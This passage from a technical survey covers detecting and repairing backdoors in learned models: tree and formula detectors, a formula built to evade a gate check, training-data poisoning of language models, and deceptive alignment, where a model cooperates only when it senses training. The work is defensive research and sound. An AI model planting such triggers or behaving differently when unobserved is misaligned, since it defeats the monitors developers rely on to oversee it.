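A different alteration would not help the attacker. Suppose the trigger's path tested at most seven bits in the original tree and at most seven in the altered one. Together the two paths would fix at most 14 bits, so at least one input in 16,384 would follow both. The trees would disagree on all those inputs, which is again too many.

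Some original trees have long paths, but random inputs seldom take them. A leaf whose path tests eight or more bits receives at most one input in 256, so 16 such leaves receive at most 6.25% of inputs. The detector therefore wins at least 93.75% of games. This guarantee also depends on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it would pick an input with a long path in the original tree and give it a short one in the altered tree.

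In general, for trees with at most s leaves and ε below δ²/s², the detector rejects if

2^(−number of different bits on the path) ≤ δ/s,

and wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The example uses s = 16 and δ = 0.1. The detector evaluates the tree once and needs no other inputs, whereas any learning algorithm has to see many examples. The proof requires uniformly random inputs, however, and a tree shows openly how it reached its answer, which a large neural network does not.

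### The search for a class that is defendable but not learnable

Decision trees do not show that an efficient defender can exist where no efficient learner does. Christiano and colleagues know of no proof that an efficient algorithm can or cannot learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it can choose the inputs, as a defender who holds the tree can. The class of random functions does separate defending from learning, but it is artificial. AISI lists finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as an open problem.

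Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas of polynomial size as a candidate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them. A defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, much as the tree detector looks for an unusually long path, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Its four-bit version starts from the formula "x₃ and x₄", which the attacker replaces with

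((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

This simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)", so it differs from the original only on the input 1110. With 40 bits, the corresponding formulas differ on about one input in a trillion. Yet every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of input values on at least one in eight random inputs. In the simplified version, the part that joins x₁ through x₃₉ with "and" would almost never output 1, so the trigger would stand out. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

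### Faults planted through training data

In the proof about circuits, the attacker writes the altered circuit directly. Many real attacks instead add mislabelled examples to the training data, so that the model learns to misbehave whenever an input satisfies some hidden rule. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a rule cannot be both easy to install and hard to recover.

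If the rule affects training only through the labels, a training program that installs it has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they satisfy the rule, could run the same program and use the resulting model to screen new inputs. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn could not be installed this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule with a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

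The result makes the worst-case theorem about circuits less worrying for this kind of attack, but doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or manipulate the random choices in training. The defender also needs representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to find. A defender who has only the model and one suspicious input is in the same position as the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game.

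### Models that behave differently outside training

Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects cues that it is in training. This is a version of the danger described in the first section. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* does not cooperate. Judging one input at a time makes sense here because a developer can run a monitor alongside the deployed model.

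The researchers point out a flaw in the analogy. The game's attacker must be able to plant a fault at a random trigger. Deceptive behaviour would instead arise from the architecture and the training data, and nothing would make its triggers random. The inputs that trigger it might never occur in training, in which case the guarantee for the voting method would not apply.

Relearning the model is also a doubtful defence if ordinary learning produced the deceptive behaviour, because the new copies might behave the same way. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for detectors that examine how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, though they have few examples. Such a detector might detect that the part of the model that recognises training is active on the trigger but not on most other inputs.

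The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the secret key behind the original circuit could easily detect the trigger. A developer would at least have the record of training, which might similarly make detection feasible for a trained model. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender receives this kind of information.

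### Repairing an answer without detecting a fault

A verifier can sometimes obtain a reliable answer without finding out whether the model's own answer is wrong. Suppose a model P should multiply any whole number from 0 to 999 by a fixed coefficient and keep the last three digits. It is wrong on 1% of inputs, which an attacker has chosen. To find the answer for x, the verifier picks a random number u and computes

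P(x + u) − P(u),

keeping only the last three digits at each step. Whatever x is, x + u and u are each uniformly random, so the chance that P is wrong on either is at most 2%. If the verifier does this 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a mistake is at most about 3 in 100 million. The verifier doesn't need to know the coefficient.

This technique, called self-correction, dates from the 1980s. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to learned models. One of the paper's methods covers predictions that should be close to a weighted sum of n input numbers plus a constant, with inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. Adding a random u to x could produce an input outside the region, so the method picks two random points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed when taken alone. It extends the line through the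 model's predictions at these points to estimate the value at x, repeats this with other pairs of points, and takes the median of the estimates.

The method uses no labelled examples, and the number of times it runs the model does not depend on n. Learning the weights from scratch would take on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 input numbers, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs to give an answer accurate to within 1 unit.

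For some functions of n bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can repair the whole model. They run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm from the previous section on the suspect model to find its large Fourier coefficients. If the model has few enough errors, the true function's large coefficients are also large in the model. They then estimate these coefficients from fresh labelled examples, so the repaired model hardly depends on where the attacker placed the errors. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, the repair takes polynomial time, while a standard learning algorithm that uses only random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits. The suspect model's error rate must already be very low, about one in a million for 1,000 bits, ignoring constants.

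These repairs work even if the attacker chooses the input, which Christiano and colleagues' game does not allow. However, they assume that the correct labels nearly follow a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a function with large Fourier coefficients. A verifier can check the model's average accuracy on a fresh sample, but generally cannot check that the correct labels have the assumed form.

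### When repair is possible but detection is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with repair when the developer is honest but an attacker chooses the inputs. A detector must flag any input on which the model is wrong. A repairer must either flag the input or answer it correctly. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs.

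For classification, a detector is possible exactly when a repairer is. A detector becomes a repairer by returning the model's answer whenever it raises no flag. A repairer can act as a detector by flagging inputs where its answer differs from the model's, because two different labels for the same input cannot both be correct.

The comparison fails for tasks with many correct answers, such as writing text, because two good answers usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind for which repair is possible but detection is not, under several cryptographic assumptions. Each input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher. Training on K examples lets a model answer inputs up to a level proportional to K. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until it fails, which takes about √K rounds. Encryption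 hides the level of some inputs, so a detector cannot identify the attacker's input as too hard.

A repairer can still answer the input by collecting about √K more examples, which is about 1,000 if the model trained on a million, ignoring constants. No efficient detector works for this task, even with many more examples than training used.
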